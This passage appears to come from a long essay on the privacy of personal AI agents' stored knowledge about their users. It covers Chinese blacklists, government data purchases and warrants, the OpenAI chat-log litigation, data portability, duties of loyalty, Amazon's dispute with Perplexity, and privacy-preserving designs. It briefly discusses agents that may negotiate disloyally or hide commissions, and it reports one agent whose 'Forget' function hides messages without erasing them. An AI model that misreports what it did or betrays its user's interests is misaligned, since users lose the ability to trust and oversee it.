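
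### The court blacklist

The part of the system that has restricted the most people, a court blacklist, is also one of the simplest. If someone disobeys a court order to repay a loan, the court can put their name and part of their identity number on a public website, which the Supreme People's Court opened in 2013. The courts also share the list with airlines and railways, which refuse to sell tickets to anyone on it. An airline can enforce the ban without knowing why the person owes money or where they want to go. People on the list also can't buy luxury goods or serve as company executives.

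By July 2019, courts had put more than 14.5 million people on the list, a little over 1% of China's adults. The bans had blocked about 27.3 million purchases of plane tickets and nearly 6 million of train tickets, according to Xinhua's *Chinese courts blacklist over 14.5 mln defaulters* (2019). The 14.5 million figure includes people who had since left the list.

It is harder to establish whether the list makes people pay. China Daily's *Blacklist forces 2.5m to comply with court orders* (2018) credits the list with 2.46 million cases of compliance, about 23% of the names that courts had added by then. But some of these people would have paid anyway, and courts were also freezing accounts and bringing criminal charges. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much the travel ban contributed.

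In 2024, courts added 2.457 million names to the list and removed 2.821 million, according to court figures reported by Zhitong Finance (2025). That was the first year the list shrank, and Cao (2026), in *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings*, reports that it shrank again in 2025. The court regards this as proof that enforcement works, but the list could also shrink if judges added fewer people or removed them more readily. Cao also describes a debtor who evaded the bans, taking 25 trips abroad and making over 100 transfers through his parents-in-law's bank cards before a court convicted him.

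The list has also hurt people who owed nothing. Horsley describes a student who wrongly lost a university place because his father hadn't repaid a loan, and a man whose credit card application was rejected because nobody had told the bank he was off the list. In Inner Mongolia, officials threatened to blacklist parents who took their children out of schools with a compulsory Mandarin curriculum, according to MERICS. The officials needed no new information about the parents to apply this political pressure.

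### Points in Rongcheng and "Meritown"

Some cities did give residents scores. Brussee lists Suining, which reportedly deducted points for petitioning the government, and Rongcheng, which deducted them for littering or jaywalking. Suzhou planned penalties for cheating in online games.

The sociologists Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas studied one such scheme in a city of a million people that they call Meritown. SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, a Stanford research brief, summarizes their findings. Every adult started with 1,000 points and gained or lost points under 389 rules. Top scorers got discounts on heating, and the police monitored those with the lowest grade. Three hundred hours of volunteering earned 50 points, the same number deducted for abusing a family member. Two thirds of the political offences involved petitioning the local government, which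 is legal.

Meritown therefore comes fairly close to the popular image, but only 19 of about 330 cities had a scheme of this kind. Its information was crude. Staff of village and neighbourhood committees reported who had sorted their rubbish badly, and officials decided how many points each act was worth. The city did not learn from residents what they cared about. Fifty points might matter a lot to a civil servant hoping for promotion but hardly at all to a farmer who never expected a reward.

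In 2019, the central government said that cities could not use scores to penalize people. Rongcheng made its scheme voluntary in 2021 and limited it to rewards. Brussee says few people use the surviving schemes and compares them to airline loyalty programmes.

### Sesame Credit

Another source of the myth is Sesame Credit, a private score that Ant, the payments company affiliated with Alibaba, launched in 2015. It ranges from 350 to 950 and takes account of shopping as well as borrowing. Customers who opt in and score highly can get easier credit and other rewards, such as rentals without a deposit.

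China's central bank invited Ant and seven other companies to prepare for credit-reporting licences in 2015, but none of them qualified. In 2018 it licensed one new company, Baihang, in which all eight hold shares. Ant's purchase data are much closer to a preference model than anything on the court's list. But the official system does not use the data that shopping and social media companies hold about their users, according to The Spectator's *Chinese Whispers*, a podcast with Brussee and Daum.

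Agencies struggle to share even the data they have. MERICS found that central databases effectively received only 10% to 25% of the records on various specialized blacklists.

### Narrower lists and a law still in draft

In November 2022, the government published a draft social credit law for public comment. NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law* still listed it as "not yet enacted" in January 2026. In March 2025, the Communist Party and the State Council issued guidelines that keep the blacklists and the penalties shared between agencies, but call for a firmer legal basis and a standard way for people to repair their records.

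Measures in 2026 continue in this direction. In July, the financial regulator issued trial rules that call for caution in adding names to its list of serious offenders (Jiang, 2026, *金融监管总局规范严重失信主体名单管理*). Liu (2026), in *今年已有1219户重大税收违法失信主体修复信用*, reported for the state news agency that 1,219 tax offenders got off a public list early in the first nine months of the year by paying 1.355 billion yuan in taxes, fees and fines, up 31% on the previous year.

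Getting off a list doesn't necessarily erase the record. According to *信用修复没有方便之门* (2026), a commentary in the newspaper Economic Daily, credit repair only changes a record's status from "not repaired" to "repaired".

### Do Chinese citizens approve?

The best-known evidence on public opinion of social credit comes from Genia Kostka, a political scientist in Berlin. In 2018 she surveyed 2,209 Chinese internet users online, matching the sample to the online population by age, gender and region, and she also conducted dozens of interviews. According to an article for Good Authority, a political science site, 80% of respondents approved of social credit systems and only 1% disapproved.

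Much of this approval may be for Sesame Credit. MERICS's *China's social credit systems are highly popular* reports that over 80% of respondents used a commercial system, but only 7% knew they were part of a local government pilot. Even among those living in pilot areas, only 11% knew it. Some may also have been resigned to surveillance. In FES's *Closing Regulatory Loopholes or Imposing Total Control?*, Kostka writes that most were convinced the intelligence services could access such data anyway.

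In a later experiment by Xu Xu, Kostka and Xun Cao, learning about the social credit system's potential for repression reduced support for it by 12%, according to SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China’s Social Credit System*. State media rarely mention this potential, and only 2.8% of the 650 reports the researchers analysed portrayed the system negatively.

A deeper problem is that people who fear their government may not answer honestly. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick (2024) measured this in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* using list experiments, in which people say how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. A random half get one extra, sensitive statement, and the difference between the two groups' averages gives an estimate of the share who agree with it. More than 90% of respondents said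 they supported the Communist Party when asked directly, compared with 50% to 70% under the list method. If people exaggerate their support for social credit to a similar degree, a majority might still approve, but the 1% who said they disapprove would be a serious undercount.

### What a preference model would add for a state

China's harshest nationwide sanctions came from combining simple lists, and democracies use the same method. American states report parents who owe more than $2,500 in child support, and the State Department refuses them passports. A government can punish people without reading their agents' memories, so the question is what those memories would let it do that a list doesn't.

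A state with access to preference models could punish each person by taking away what they most want to keep. A flight ban doesn't affect someone who never flies, but that person may be desperate to keep a market stall or a daughter's place at school, and would very likely have mentioned it to their agent. The threats in Inner Mongolia show that officials already target what they think people fear losing. It is conjecture that they would use preference models to do this more precisely.

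A state could also offer each person the smallest inducement they would accept. In 2013, the sociologists Ching Kwan Lee and Yonghong Zhang described how local Chinese officials haggle with protesters and pay them to go home. Suppose someone demands 200,000 yuan for a demolished house but would settle for 80,000. An official who knew the lower figure could offer only that, like the dealer who knows that the hatchback's owner will take $400. The haggling is well documented, but there is no evidence that officials have used an AI agent's data for it.

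The third use is to predict dissent. Suppose 100 people in a city of a million will organise a protest next year, and a program that reads everyone's preference model correctly flags 90 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it produces about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one in a hundred of the people it flags are organisers. No fair court could convict on that evidence, but a police force willing to question 10,000 people might still find it useful. Some police forces have acted on much weaker signs. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app used in Xinjiang and found that it flagged people as suspicious for using too much electricity or avoiding their front door.

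Some evidence suggests that authoritarian states become more repressive when they learn more about their citizens' views. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), Xu Xu compared Chinese counties before and after they installed digital surveillance systems. Spending on public security and arrests of activists went up, while spending on public goods went down. Xu argues that a government has to keep everyone fairly content when it can't identify its opponents, but only needs to arrest them once it knows who they are. These systems recorded far less than a personal agent does, so preference models might strengthen the effect if people kept confiding in their agents.

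### States as customers

A government can buy personal data without running a blacklist or hosting an agent. In 2021, the US Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it bought phone location data from brokers and had searched the US portion without a warrant five times in two and a half years. In early 2024, Wyden released a letter in which the National Security Agency acknowledged buying records of Americans' internet traffic.

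Agencies justify this with a narrow reading of *Carpenter v. United States*, a 2018 case in which the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of someone's location history from a phone company. They argue that the ruling limits only what the government can force a company to hand over, so agencies can still buy data on the open market. In April 2024, the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 to close this gap, but the Senate never took up the bill.

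So far the agencies have bought the kinds of data brokers sell, such as location and browsing records, not preference models. OpenAI, Google and Meta do not sell their users' conversations. But if a struggling host began to sell summaries of its users, the agencies could, by their own reasoning, buy them like any other customer.

### Warrants, preserved chats and 20 million logs

A host may have to give user data to the government even if it won't sell that data. In the United States, investigators can get basic account details with a subpoena, but they generally need a warrant from a judge to get the content of messages. In October 2025, *Forbes* reported the first known warrant for ChatGPT records. A man suspected of running child abuse websites had told an undercover agent about two harmless prompts he had given ChatGPT, and investigators ordered OpenAI to identify the account behind them.

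Police usually use a warrant to get a named suspect's data, but this warrant used data to identify an unknown person, which works only if a company can search the records of many users. Police have done the same with search engines. After a house fire killed five people in Denver in 2020, Google gave them information about who had searched for the address. Colorado's highest court allowed the evidence in 2023 because the police had acted in good faith, but it did not decide whether such warrants are generally lawful. A host with central visibility could answer far more intrusive questions, such as whose agents had helped plan a strike.

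Private lawsuits can also force companies to keep users' chats. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times* and other publishers, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have erased, including those users had deleted. The publishers feared that people were deleting evidence that ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. One user tried to intervene, arguing that the order amounted to mass surveillance, but Wang rejected the request. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended that September.

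In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers a sample of 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that 99.99% of them were irrelevant to the case. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026, partly because users had submitted their conversations voluntarily. The lawyers must keep the sample confidential, and they want it as evidence about the software, not its users. Still, the case involved chats from millions of people under no suspicion, and the preservation order overrode OpenAI's promise to erase chats that users had deleted.

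Courts disagree about whether a chat can be used against the person who wrote it. In February 2026, in *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could read what a businessman charged with fraud had written with Claude about his defence. Rakoff reasoned that Claude isn't a lawyer and that Anthropic had told users in its privacy policy that it might disclose data to the authorities. On the same day in Michigan, in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a magistrate judge protected the ChatGPT material of a woman who was representing herself, reasoning that ChatGPT is a tool and that using it doesn't amount to disclosing the material to an opponent. Both rulings concern the rules that shield the preparation of a legal case, so they don't settle when police need a warrant.

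*Heppner* also shows how a democratic state can be the other party in a negotiation. Most federal criminal cases end in a guilty plea, often after bargaining with the government over the charges or sentence. A defendant who asks an assistant whether to accept four years in prison has written down something very close to the longest sentence they would accept.

### Do warrants and courts make the difference?

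American demands for data differ greatly from social credit. A judge has to approve a warrant, a defendant can challenge the evidence, and OpenAI fought the publishers' demands in public. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist intelligence work, and Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party. In Pettit's terms, a state that has to justify each search to an independent judge has much less power to interfere at will.

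The protection has gaps. No judge reviews a purchase. A court can also forbid a company to tell a user about a warrant, and a user who never learns of a search can't contest it. A court's involvement isn't enough by itself, since people are put on China's best-known blacklist because of a court judgment. The court also has to be independent, and the person affected has to be able to get a hearing. Horsley found that the agencies behind China's blacklists did not always notify people or give them a chance to object.

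The laws that protect stored data can also change while the data still exists. Chinese cities stopped deducting points because Beijing told them to, and no court could have stopped Beijing from extending the schemes instead. American users have better protection, but a preference model built up over ten years could outlast several governments and the rules under which its user first agreed to it. The surest way for a host to refuse a state's demand for user data is to hold no data that the host itself can read.

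## Whether switching, portability and legal duties restrain a host

A host that can read its users' preference models may still treat those users well if it would otherwise lose them or end up in court. Krier relies mainly on the threat of losing users. He points to near-zero switching costs, falling prices and the many companies that can now build or adapt an agent. He allows that markets may sometimes need help, for instance from a "right to an agent" or public oversight. Kapoor and colleagues, however, expect an agent's accumulated knowledge to lock users in.

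### Leaving a disloyal agent

Suppose the hatchback's owner would pay $100 to avoid teaching a new agent everything the old one knows. If the current host costs them $4 a month through worse deals, switching pays off only after 25 months, even if they notice the full loss. If a transfer tool reduces the cost of moving to $20, switching pays off after five months. A host can therefore exploit its users roughly up to the cost of leaving, and anything that lowers this cost protects them. Rivals can also lower it by offering new customers free months, though they may plan to recover the money once those customers have settled in.

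Easy switching isn't enough to restrain a host if people never try the alternatives. Changing search engines takes almost no effort, yet most people stay with Google. In a field experiment published in 2025, the economist Hunt Allcott and co-authors required Google users to actively choose a search engine, which raised the share of Microsoft's Bing by only 1.1 percentage points. When the researchers paid people to use Bing for two weeks, 33% preferred to keep it. Many had apparently underestimated Bing, though they could have tried it for free at any time. A personal agent is harder to try, because it isn't much use until it has access to a mailbox and a means of payment. People with a weaker agent also often don't notice that it is weaker.

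Users do leave over conduct they can see. At the end of February 2026, after OpenAI agreed to supply the US Defense Department, American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app nearly quadrupled in a day, according to the analytics firm Sensor Tower. Users are probably less likely to leave over a hidden commission on a used car, because it would not make front-page news as that agreement did.

The stored knowledge that keeps people with an agent may also be worth less than they think. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, cites a test in which the facts an agent had stored were later reversed. An agent that only added to its notes scored 0.21, while one with no memory scored 0.31. Few people's lives change that completely, but someone who has changed jobs, moved house and had a child might do better to start again.

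No one seems to have published a study of how many people switch personal agents, or how much worse their new agent serves them at first. The near-zero switching costs that Krier expects and the lock-in that Kapoor and colleagues expect are both still forecasts.

### What users can take with them

Companies have begun to make it easier for people to switch to their own chatbots. In spring 2026 Anthropic and Google promoted tools for importing memories from rival chatbots into Claude and Gemini. The user pastes a prepared request into the old chatbot, which lists the memories it has stored, and then pastes that list into the new one. Gemini also accepts an archive of past chats.

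This method transfers only what the old assistant writes down. The list may omit things the assistant would have inferred when needed, such as that its user accepts low offers when rent is due. Anything in learned weights is not transferred, and the user must reconnect each account. Reconnecting the mailbox, however, gives the new agent the landlord's email and years of other evidence.

*LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a new agent can learn from old records. Fifteen people downloaded their data from Amazon, Google and X, and an agent built on Claude used a year of their records to try to predict their Amazon purchases over the next three months. It ranked the products they later bought alongside 40 decoys. With Amazon data alone, its top five contained an average of 60.1% of the products they bought.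 Adding Google searches and YouTube history raised this to 63.9%.

An agent that had never dealt with these people could therefore learn a good deal about them from their files. But the test was small, and people who buy the same coffee every month are easy to predict. The test also covered only what people buy, not the most they would pay.

Wang and colleagues argue that only users can combine data from rival platforms, so an agent working for the user can know more than any platform does. A host that can read the combined data shares that advantage.

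Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right to obtain personal data they have "provided" to a company, in a machine-readable form, and pass it to another. EU privacy regulators interpret "provided" to include data the company observed, such as a search history, but not data it inferred. Under that interpretation, if the hatchback's owner tells an agent that they would accept $400, they can take that statement with them, but the host doesn't have to hand over the same conclusion if the agent inferred it from their emails.

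Europeans can generally ask to see the personal data a company holds about them, including inferences, and have mistakes corrected. Loomba and Leong (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, point out that California's privacy law also counts inferences used to profile someone as personal information. They add that an agent's saved memories usually sit in searchable storage, so a company can find and correct them much more easily than information in a model's learned weights. But these rights cover only saved inferences. If an agent works out a limit price from the mailbox each time it bargains and never saves the result, there is no inference to inspect or export.

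The EU's Digital Markets Act goes further for "gatekeepers", the very large platforms that the European Commission designates. They must provide continuous, real-time access to data that users supply or generate, so a new agent could stay up to date without repeated downloads. Article 5(2) also forbids them from combining personal data across their services without the user's consent. This rule could stop Meta from adding the data Muse holds about a European user to that person's Facebook profile. According to Wang and colleagues, the Commission fined Meta €200 million in April 2025 for getting round the rule by making users choose between consenting and paying.

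The act can apply to virtual assistants, but by the end of 2025 the Commission had not designated any AI assistant, and OpenAI was not a gatekeeper. Wang and colleagues warn that platforms have the motive and the means to do no more than the law requires. For example, a host could hand over ten years of chats in a format that rivals struggle to read.

### The copy left behind

When a user moves a preference model to a new host, the old host keeps the original. Under the GDPR, the user has to request its erasure separately. Someone who tries three agents in three years and deletes nothing may leave their records with three companies. A record that they would accept $400 for a car soon goes out of date, but a record of their debts, their health or the products they tend to overspend on can stay useful for years.

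Deleting the original is harder than it looks. *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation* (Rojas, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's help pages, a memory summary can remain for 30 days after the user deletes the chat it came from. If OpenAI then erases the summary, the delay matters mostly for information about urgent needs, such as rent due on Friday.

A "forget" button that erases nothing would be more serious. WebWire's *Your AI agent remembers. Can you trust it?*, a press release about work by the Canadian research institute Mila and Mozilla, mentions an investigation that found one personal agent's "Forget" function hides messages from the user without erasing them. The release doesn't name the agent or describe the investigation, so the finding can't be generalized to other agents. It does show why a message's disappearance from the screen is poor evidence that it was deleted.

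Regulators have brought cases over similar failures before. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle US government allegations that it had kept children's recordings from its Alexa voice assistant and had failed to delete all the transcripts when parents asked. In 2021 the photo app Everalbum settled allegations that it had kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The FTC made it delete the photos and the face-recognition models it had trained with them. Regulators can therefore make a company delete a trained model, but they would probably hesitate to do this to a language model that serves millions of people just because some of its training chats should have been erased.

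### A duty of loyalty

Lawyers and doctors also learn their clients' secrets, and the law doesn't rely on the threat of losing clients to keep them honest. They are fiduciaries, which means they have a legal duty to put their clients' interests before their own in certain matters. The Yale law professor Jack Balkin proposed in 2016 that online companies should be "information fiduciaries". Much like a lawyer's clients, their users depend on them, reveal a great deal to them and can't check what they do. Balkin would impose duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, but weaker ones than a doctor has. A company could still make money from advertising, for example, as long as it didn't manipulate or betray its users.

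In 2019 Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen published the best-known objection to the proposal. Directors of a company incorporated in Delaware, as many large American companies are, already owe a duty to its shareholders. Khan and Pozen argued that if the company earns its money by keeping users hooked and collecting their data, its directors can't be loyal to both shareholders and users. They also thought the proposal was too vague to enforce and might distract lawmakers from breaking up dominant companies or banning harmful business models.

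Balkin replied that directors owe shareholders only the profits that the law allows, so obeying a statute that required loyalty to users would not betray them. Andrew Tuch, another legal scholar, added that banks and investment advisers already owe duties to both their clients and their shareholders. These replies answer the legal part of the objection well. OpenAI and Anthropic can also point out that they are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh interests besides shareholders' returns, though only shareholders can sue the directors for failing to do so.

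The replies are less convincing about incentives, because a host that takes commissions would be under constant pressure to test the minimum loyalty to users that a court would accept.

A legal duty can fail to restrain an agent when breaches are hard to see, as happens with estate agents. American agents who represent a seller generally owe that seller loyalty, which includes not telling buyers the lowest price the seller would take. But an agent gains little from holding out for a better offer, because most of the extra money goes to the seller. A 2008 study by Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson of nearly 100,000 home sales near Chicago found that agents kept their own homes on the market about ten days longer than clients' homes and got nearly 4% more for them. No client could have proved from a single sale that the agent had advised them to accept too soon. The duty probably still deters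 worse conduct, such as taking money from a buyer to reveal the client's lowest price.

An AI agent can't owe such a duty, so the law would have to place it on the host. In 2018 senators introduced the Data Care Act, a bill similar to Balkin's proposal, but Congress did not pass it. A host that breaks an explicit promise to its users can already face a claim for deception, which gives its lawyers a reason to keep promises narrow. *亚马逊，Agent最严厉的父亲* (字母榜, 2026) reports Elon Musk's promise in October that SpaceX would pay if its agent, Grok Bot, bought the wrong thing or leaked a user's card details. The promise doesn't cover a user whose agent buys the right thing at a poor price.

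Consumer Reports, a non-profit that tests products, is trying to define loyalty more specifically. Its *Reflections from the Conference Board AI Leadership Summit* describes work with Stanford's Digital Economy Lab on "loyalty by design", a set of early principles for shopping agents. The principles cover how an agent should disclose its incentives, handle conflicts of interest and let users take their preferences elsewhere, and how testers should measure what it achieves for consumers.

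The last of these is the most promising. Disclosure alone did little in the experiment with sponsored books, but a host would find it hard to explain away a test in which its agent kept paying $950 for a car on sale elsewhere for $700. The principles are voluntary, so they will restrain a host only if customers, courts or regulators adopt them as a standard.

### Marketplaces that shut agents out

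A loyal agent is of little use if no shop admits it, and it can't put pressure on disloyal agents. The most important legal test so far is Amazon's case against Perplexity. Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the user's own computer and includes an optional assistant that can shop. The assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click.

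Amazon requires agents to identify themselves and keep to the public parts of its site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Comet did not identify itself and worked inside customers' accounts. Amazon alleges that after it put up a technical barrier in August 2025, Perplexity released an update within 24 hours to get round it, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Amazon sued that November under federal and Californian anti-hacking laws, and in March 2026 it won the temporary order against Comet.

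On 4 August an appeals court threw out the order, in Judge Milan Smith's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026). Smith reasoned that the assistant is a tool and that the user is the one who enters Amazon's computers. Perplexity's servers exchanged data with the user's browser but never directly with Amazon. He added that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal charges for helping Perplexity. On 10 September the court refused Amazon's request to reconsider, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case has gone back to the lower court.

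Amazon had argued that the assistant might choose worse prices or products and could expose customers to cyberattacks. Smith found the evidence for this weak, but did not find that shopping agents are safe. Only one of the risks that Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. Perplexity also said that it had fixed the problems and that the expert had been unable to reproduce them fully. Amazon's concern about privacy has some basis, since screenshots of a customer's account can show Perplexity what that person buys and where they live. But Amazon can read all of this too, and it sells agents and advertising of its own, so it also has commercial interests to protect.

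The ruling is narrow and favours agents that run on the user's own machine. Smith left open whether a company with more control over its agent might itself count as entering Amazon's computers. Muse runs in Meta's cloud, so Meta's machines, not the user's, contact the shop. Meta might therefore lose on the legal question that Perplexity won.

A court win for an agent's developer also doesn't oblige Amazon to let the agent in. Smith noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, and it has kept blocking agents. In September it blocked Muse, citing security, privacy and transparency, as Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. Meta had refused to withdraw the agent from the site, according to Kitson (2026) in *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta's latest AI agent*. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's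 shopping AI agent* (2026) says Google's and OpenAI's agents are next. Amazon blocked Grok Bot in October, and Musk told users to shop elsewhere, 字母榜 reports. That advice works for a phone charger that ten shops sell, but it doesn't help someone whose old orders, saved cards and returns are all at Amazon.

A rule that required agents to identify themselves and let shops refuse them only for a proven security problem would address the better arguments on both sides. Shops need identification to tell a customer's agent from an attacker's, but without the limit on refusals, it would mainly help them block honest agents.

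### Who could catch a host

Most of these measures work only if someone can discover that a host has broken the rules. Users can notice a blocked page or a missing chat archive, but they can rarely tell that a negotiation was biased.

| Measure | Abuse it could stop | Who could detect a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to leave | Bad service that users notice | Users |
| Data portability | Exploiting users who can't face starting again | Users and the new host |
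| Right to erasure | Later use, sale or theft of an old preference model | Regulators who inspect the servers, or employees |
| Consent before combining data | Using an agent's knowledge for a host's other businesses | Regulators, or employees |
| Duty of loyalty | False reports of offers, hidden commissions, passing on a limit price | Testers with many accounts, or courts that see internal records |
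| Right to bring an agent | Forcing customers to use a platform agent | The blocked user and the agent's maker |

Mila and Mozilla are trying to make hosts easier to check. WebWire describes a standard form on which a company would state what its agent's memory stores, who can read it and what users can delete. It also describes a set of tests that cover privacy, user control and security as well as performance. Such a test can show whether a memory system still retrieves something after a user deletes it, but it can't rule out a second copy on a machine the testers never see.

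To check whether an agent negotiated loyally, inspectors need a record of the information and instructions it had and the offers it rejected. A host that keeps this record for every user is easier to hold to account, but it also has a detailed history of users' negotiating limits, which an employee could misuse, a thief could steal or a court could demand.

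## Keeping the model where the host cannot read it

A host can't misuse, lose or hand over a preference model that it can't read. Several designs aim for this, and one example request shows how far each succeeds. Suppose the hatchback's new owner asks an agent to find a cheaper car insurer. They pay $1,200 a year and would switch to save $50, so their limit price is $1,150. Their mailbox contains the renewal letter, which gives them until Monday, and a garage bill for a dent they never claimed for. An insurer that would accept $900 could profit from knowing the limit and the deadline, and so could a host that earns commission from insurers.

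In every design, insurers see what the agent enters in their forms and can learn something from how it behaves. The designs differ in who can see the rest of the preference model.

### An agent in the ordinary cloud

The agent may run on the host's machines, as Muse, dots and Gemini do. The host encrypts the data on the way there and on its disks, which helps keep outsiders out. But the host has the keys, because its software needs readable text. The host can therefore read the limit price, the deadline and the garage bill.

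Only the law and the host's own promises restrict what it does with a preference model it can read, and the host can change its promises. Google had pledged to keep Gmail and Photos out of ad targeting. *Google will target ads based on Gmail, Photos data* (Sattelberg, 2026) reports an exception for people who switch on Personal Intelligence, a feature that draws on their Google accounts to tailor AI answers. They can opt out, but *Google changes its Workspace privacy promise on ads* (Mehrotra, 2026) reports that the feature then does less for them. Google needed only a new policy to make this change, because it could already read the mailboxes.

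### A data store that releases extracts

Solid, a project that the web's inventor Tim Berners-Lee started at MIT, separates people's data from the apps that use them. Each user keeps their data in a "pod", online storage that they run themselves or rent from a provider. An app has to ask for access to particular files, and the user can later withdraw that access. The car's owner could let the agent read the current policy and the car's details but not the mailbox. The agent's host would then see only those files, though it could keep copies after the owner withdrew access. The pod's provider can usually read everything in the pod unless the user encrypts it. Renting a pod therefore replaces one host with another, ideally one that earns nothing from insurance or ads.

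Pods store files, but an agent needs a profile of the person. *Puda* (Maeda, Asai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds one and lets the user decide how much detail to release. A browser extension records the pages someone visits, and software under the user's control turns the record into three versions. The detailed version lists the pages with summaries. The keyword version leaves out the pages but may still name an illness or a town. The most private version contains only entries from a fixed list of categories, so it can't include a name that isn't on the list.

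To measure the loss of quality, the researchers gave different versions to a travel-planning agent. Eight people had browsed the web as 20 invented characters. A language model scored the agent's plans from 1 to 5 on how well they matched the character's tastes, how fresh the ideas were and how sound the reasons were.

| What the travel agent received | Average score |
|---|---|
| No personal data | 2.28 |
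| Profile with name, age, gender and address | 3.30 |
| Profile and categories from a list of 26 | 3.73 |
| Profile and categories from a list of 810 | 4.20 |
| Profile and keywords (best setting) | 4.27 |
| Profile and detailed browsing history | 4.32 |

With the longer list of categories, the agent scored 97.2% of what it scored with the detailed history. This understates the loss, because a plan based on no personal data already scored 53% of that amount. The detailed history added 1.02 points to the score from the profile alone, and the categories added 0.90, or 88% as much. That is still a good result for a version that reveals none of the pages the user visited.

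The test was small, however, and the judge's scores agreed only moderately with people's. Broad categories also work better for holidays than for insurance. An insurer sets its price from exact facts, such as the model of the car and the driver's past claims, and can't give a quote based on "interested in cars". A user could give the exact facts only to insurers and let an agent that advises on policies see just the categories.

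Maeda and colleagues designed the software that enforces the user's permissions in Puda but didn't build it. They used GPT-5 nano, an OpenAI model in the cloud, to sort each history into categories because the task was too difficult for many models that run on users' devices. So in the test, they had to send the full history to another company before they could produce the most private version. They expect better small models to make this step unnecessary.

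### An agent on the user's own device

An agent that runs entirely on its user's computer has no outside host. It reads the mailbox, works out the limit price and contacts the insurers itself, and the company that trained the model receives nothing. The email provider still has the renewal letter, however, so an outside company still holds some of what the agent reads.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in August 2025 that a single top gaming graphics card, then under $2,500, could run open models that matched the leading models of six to twelve months earlier. If the gap has stayed the same, a home computer with such a card in December 2026 can run something about as good as Claude Opus 4.5, which traded competently in Anthropic's office marketplace a year ago. But the estimate is based on benchmarks, and small models often do better on those than on long tasks. In Liu's test,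 even the best open-weight agent failed its user in many scenarios.

A $2,500 card costs about $52 a month over four years, and running it at full power for an hour a day adds roughly $3 a month for electricity at typical American prices. A standard chatbot subscription costs about $20 a month. Some households can therefore afford this kind of privacy, but it costs more than twice as much as giving the data to a host, and the owner has to set it up.

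Phones have much less memory and power than home computers, so they need outside computing power for more tasks. Apple runs simpler tasks on the phone. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, its most demanding work, including "agentic tool-use and complex reasoning", goes to large models in data centres. Finding an insurer across several websites is this kind of work. Kapoor and colleagues expected in 2025 that on-device agents would be infeasible for some time, and argued that users would need affordable access to outside computing power. Their forecast now looks too pessimistic for a well-equipped home computer, but still about right for a phone.

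Many systems are only partly local. The 15 people who used an agent to predict their Amazon purchases kept their downloaded records on their own machines, but the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude models. Wang and colleagues therefore had identifying details removed from the records before the agent processed them.

### Disguising the request

A program can also do such stripping automatically. *PromptPET* (Yang and Iqbal, 2026) presents one that rewrites each prompt on the user's machine before it goes to a chatbot provider. A local model marks phrases that could feed an advertising profile and chooses what to do with each. It can delete the phrase, replace "depression" with "health" or "Mountain View" with "Palo Alto", or keep the phrase and add a decoy request. Someone who asks for a therapist then also seems to be looking for a dentist, and the program discards the answer about dentists.

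The researchers tested the program on 2,182 real prompts and scored privacy and usefulness from 0 to 1. For 73.8% of prompts, both scores were above 0.5. For 17.5%, the provider could still recover much of the profile, often from the words around the disguised phrases, and for 7.6% the answer became much less useful. Both problems occurred in the remaining 1.1%. The program added a median of 11.6 seconds to a 4.7-second wait. Its local model, Gemma 3 12B, uses about 9 GB of graphics memory, so a mid-range gaming card can run it.

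These results probably overstate the protection for someone who uses the same provider for years. The program chose decoys for 85% of the phrases, which leaves the true request in the text, and the privacy score rises when decoys dilute the profile. A provider that kept a year of prompts could notice that the old car and the overdue rent recurred while the decoys changed. Yang and Iqbal leave comparing prompts to later work. Their categories also come from the advertising industry and cover interests and demographics, so a user who wanted to hide a limit price would have to extend the list.

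Disguise does not need the provider's cooperation. If a court orders the provider to keep its users' chats, as happened to OpenAI, the provider keeps the disguised versions. But where the program had only added a decoy, anyone reading those chats would still see the true request.

### Protected hardware in the cloud

*Confidential computing* is meant to let people use a large model in a data centre without letting the operator read their data. The processor isolates part of the machine, often called an enclave, so that the operator's other software can't look inside. It also encrypts whatever the enclave keeps in memory, so that anyone who copies the memory can't read it.

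Remote attestation then proves to a remote user what the enclave is running. When the enclave starts, the hardware computes a digest of the enclave's software, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. The hardware signs this digest with a key rooted in the chip. In the simplest arrangement, the user's phone checks the signature and looks for the digest on a list of approved versions. If both checks pass, the phone encrypts the data so that only that enclave can read them.

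With this design, the car's owner could send the renewal letter, the deadline and the $1,150 to a large model, and the host would see only that an encrypted request had arrived, though the insurers would still receive their forms.

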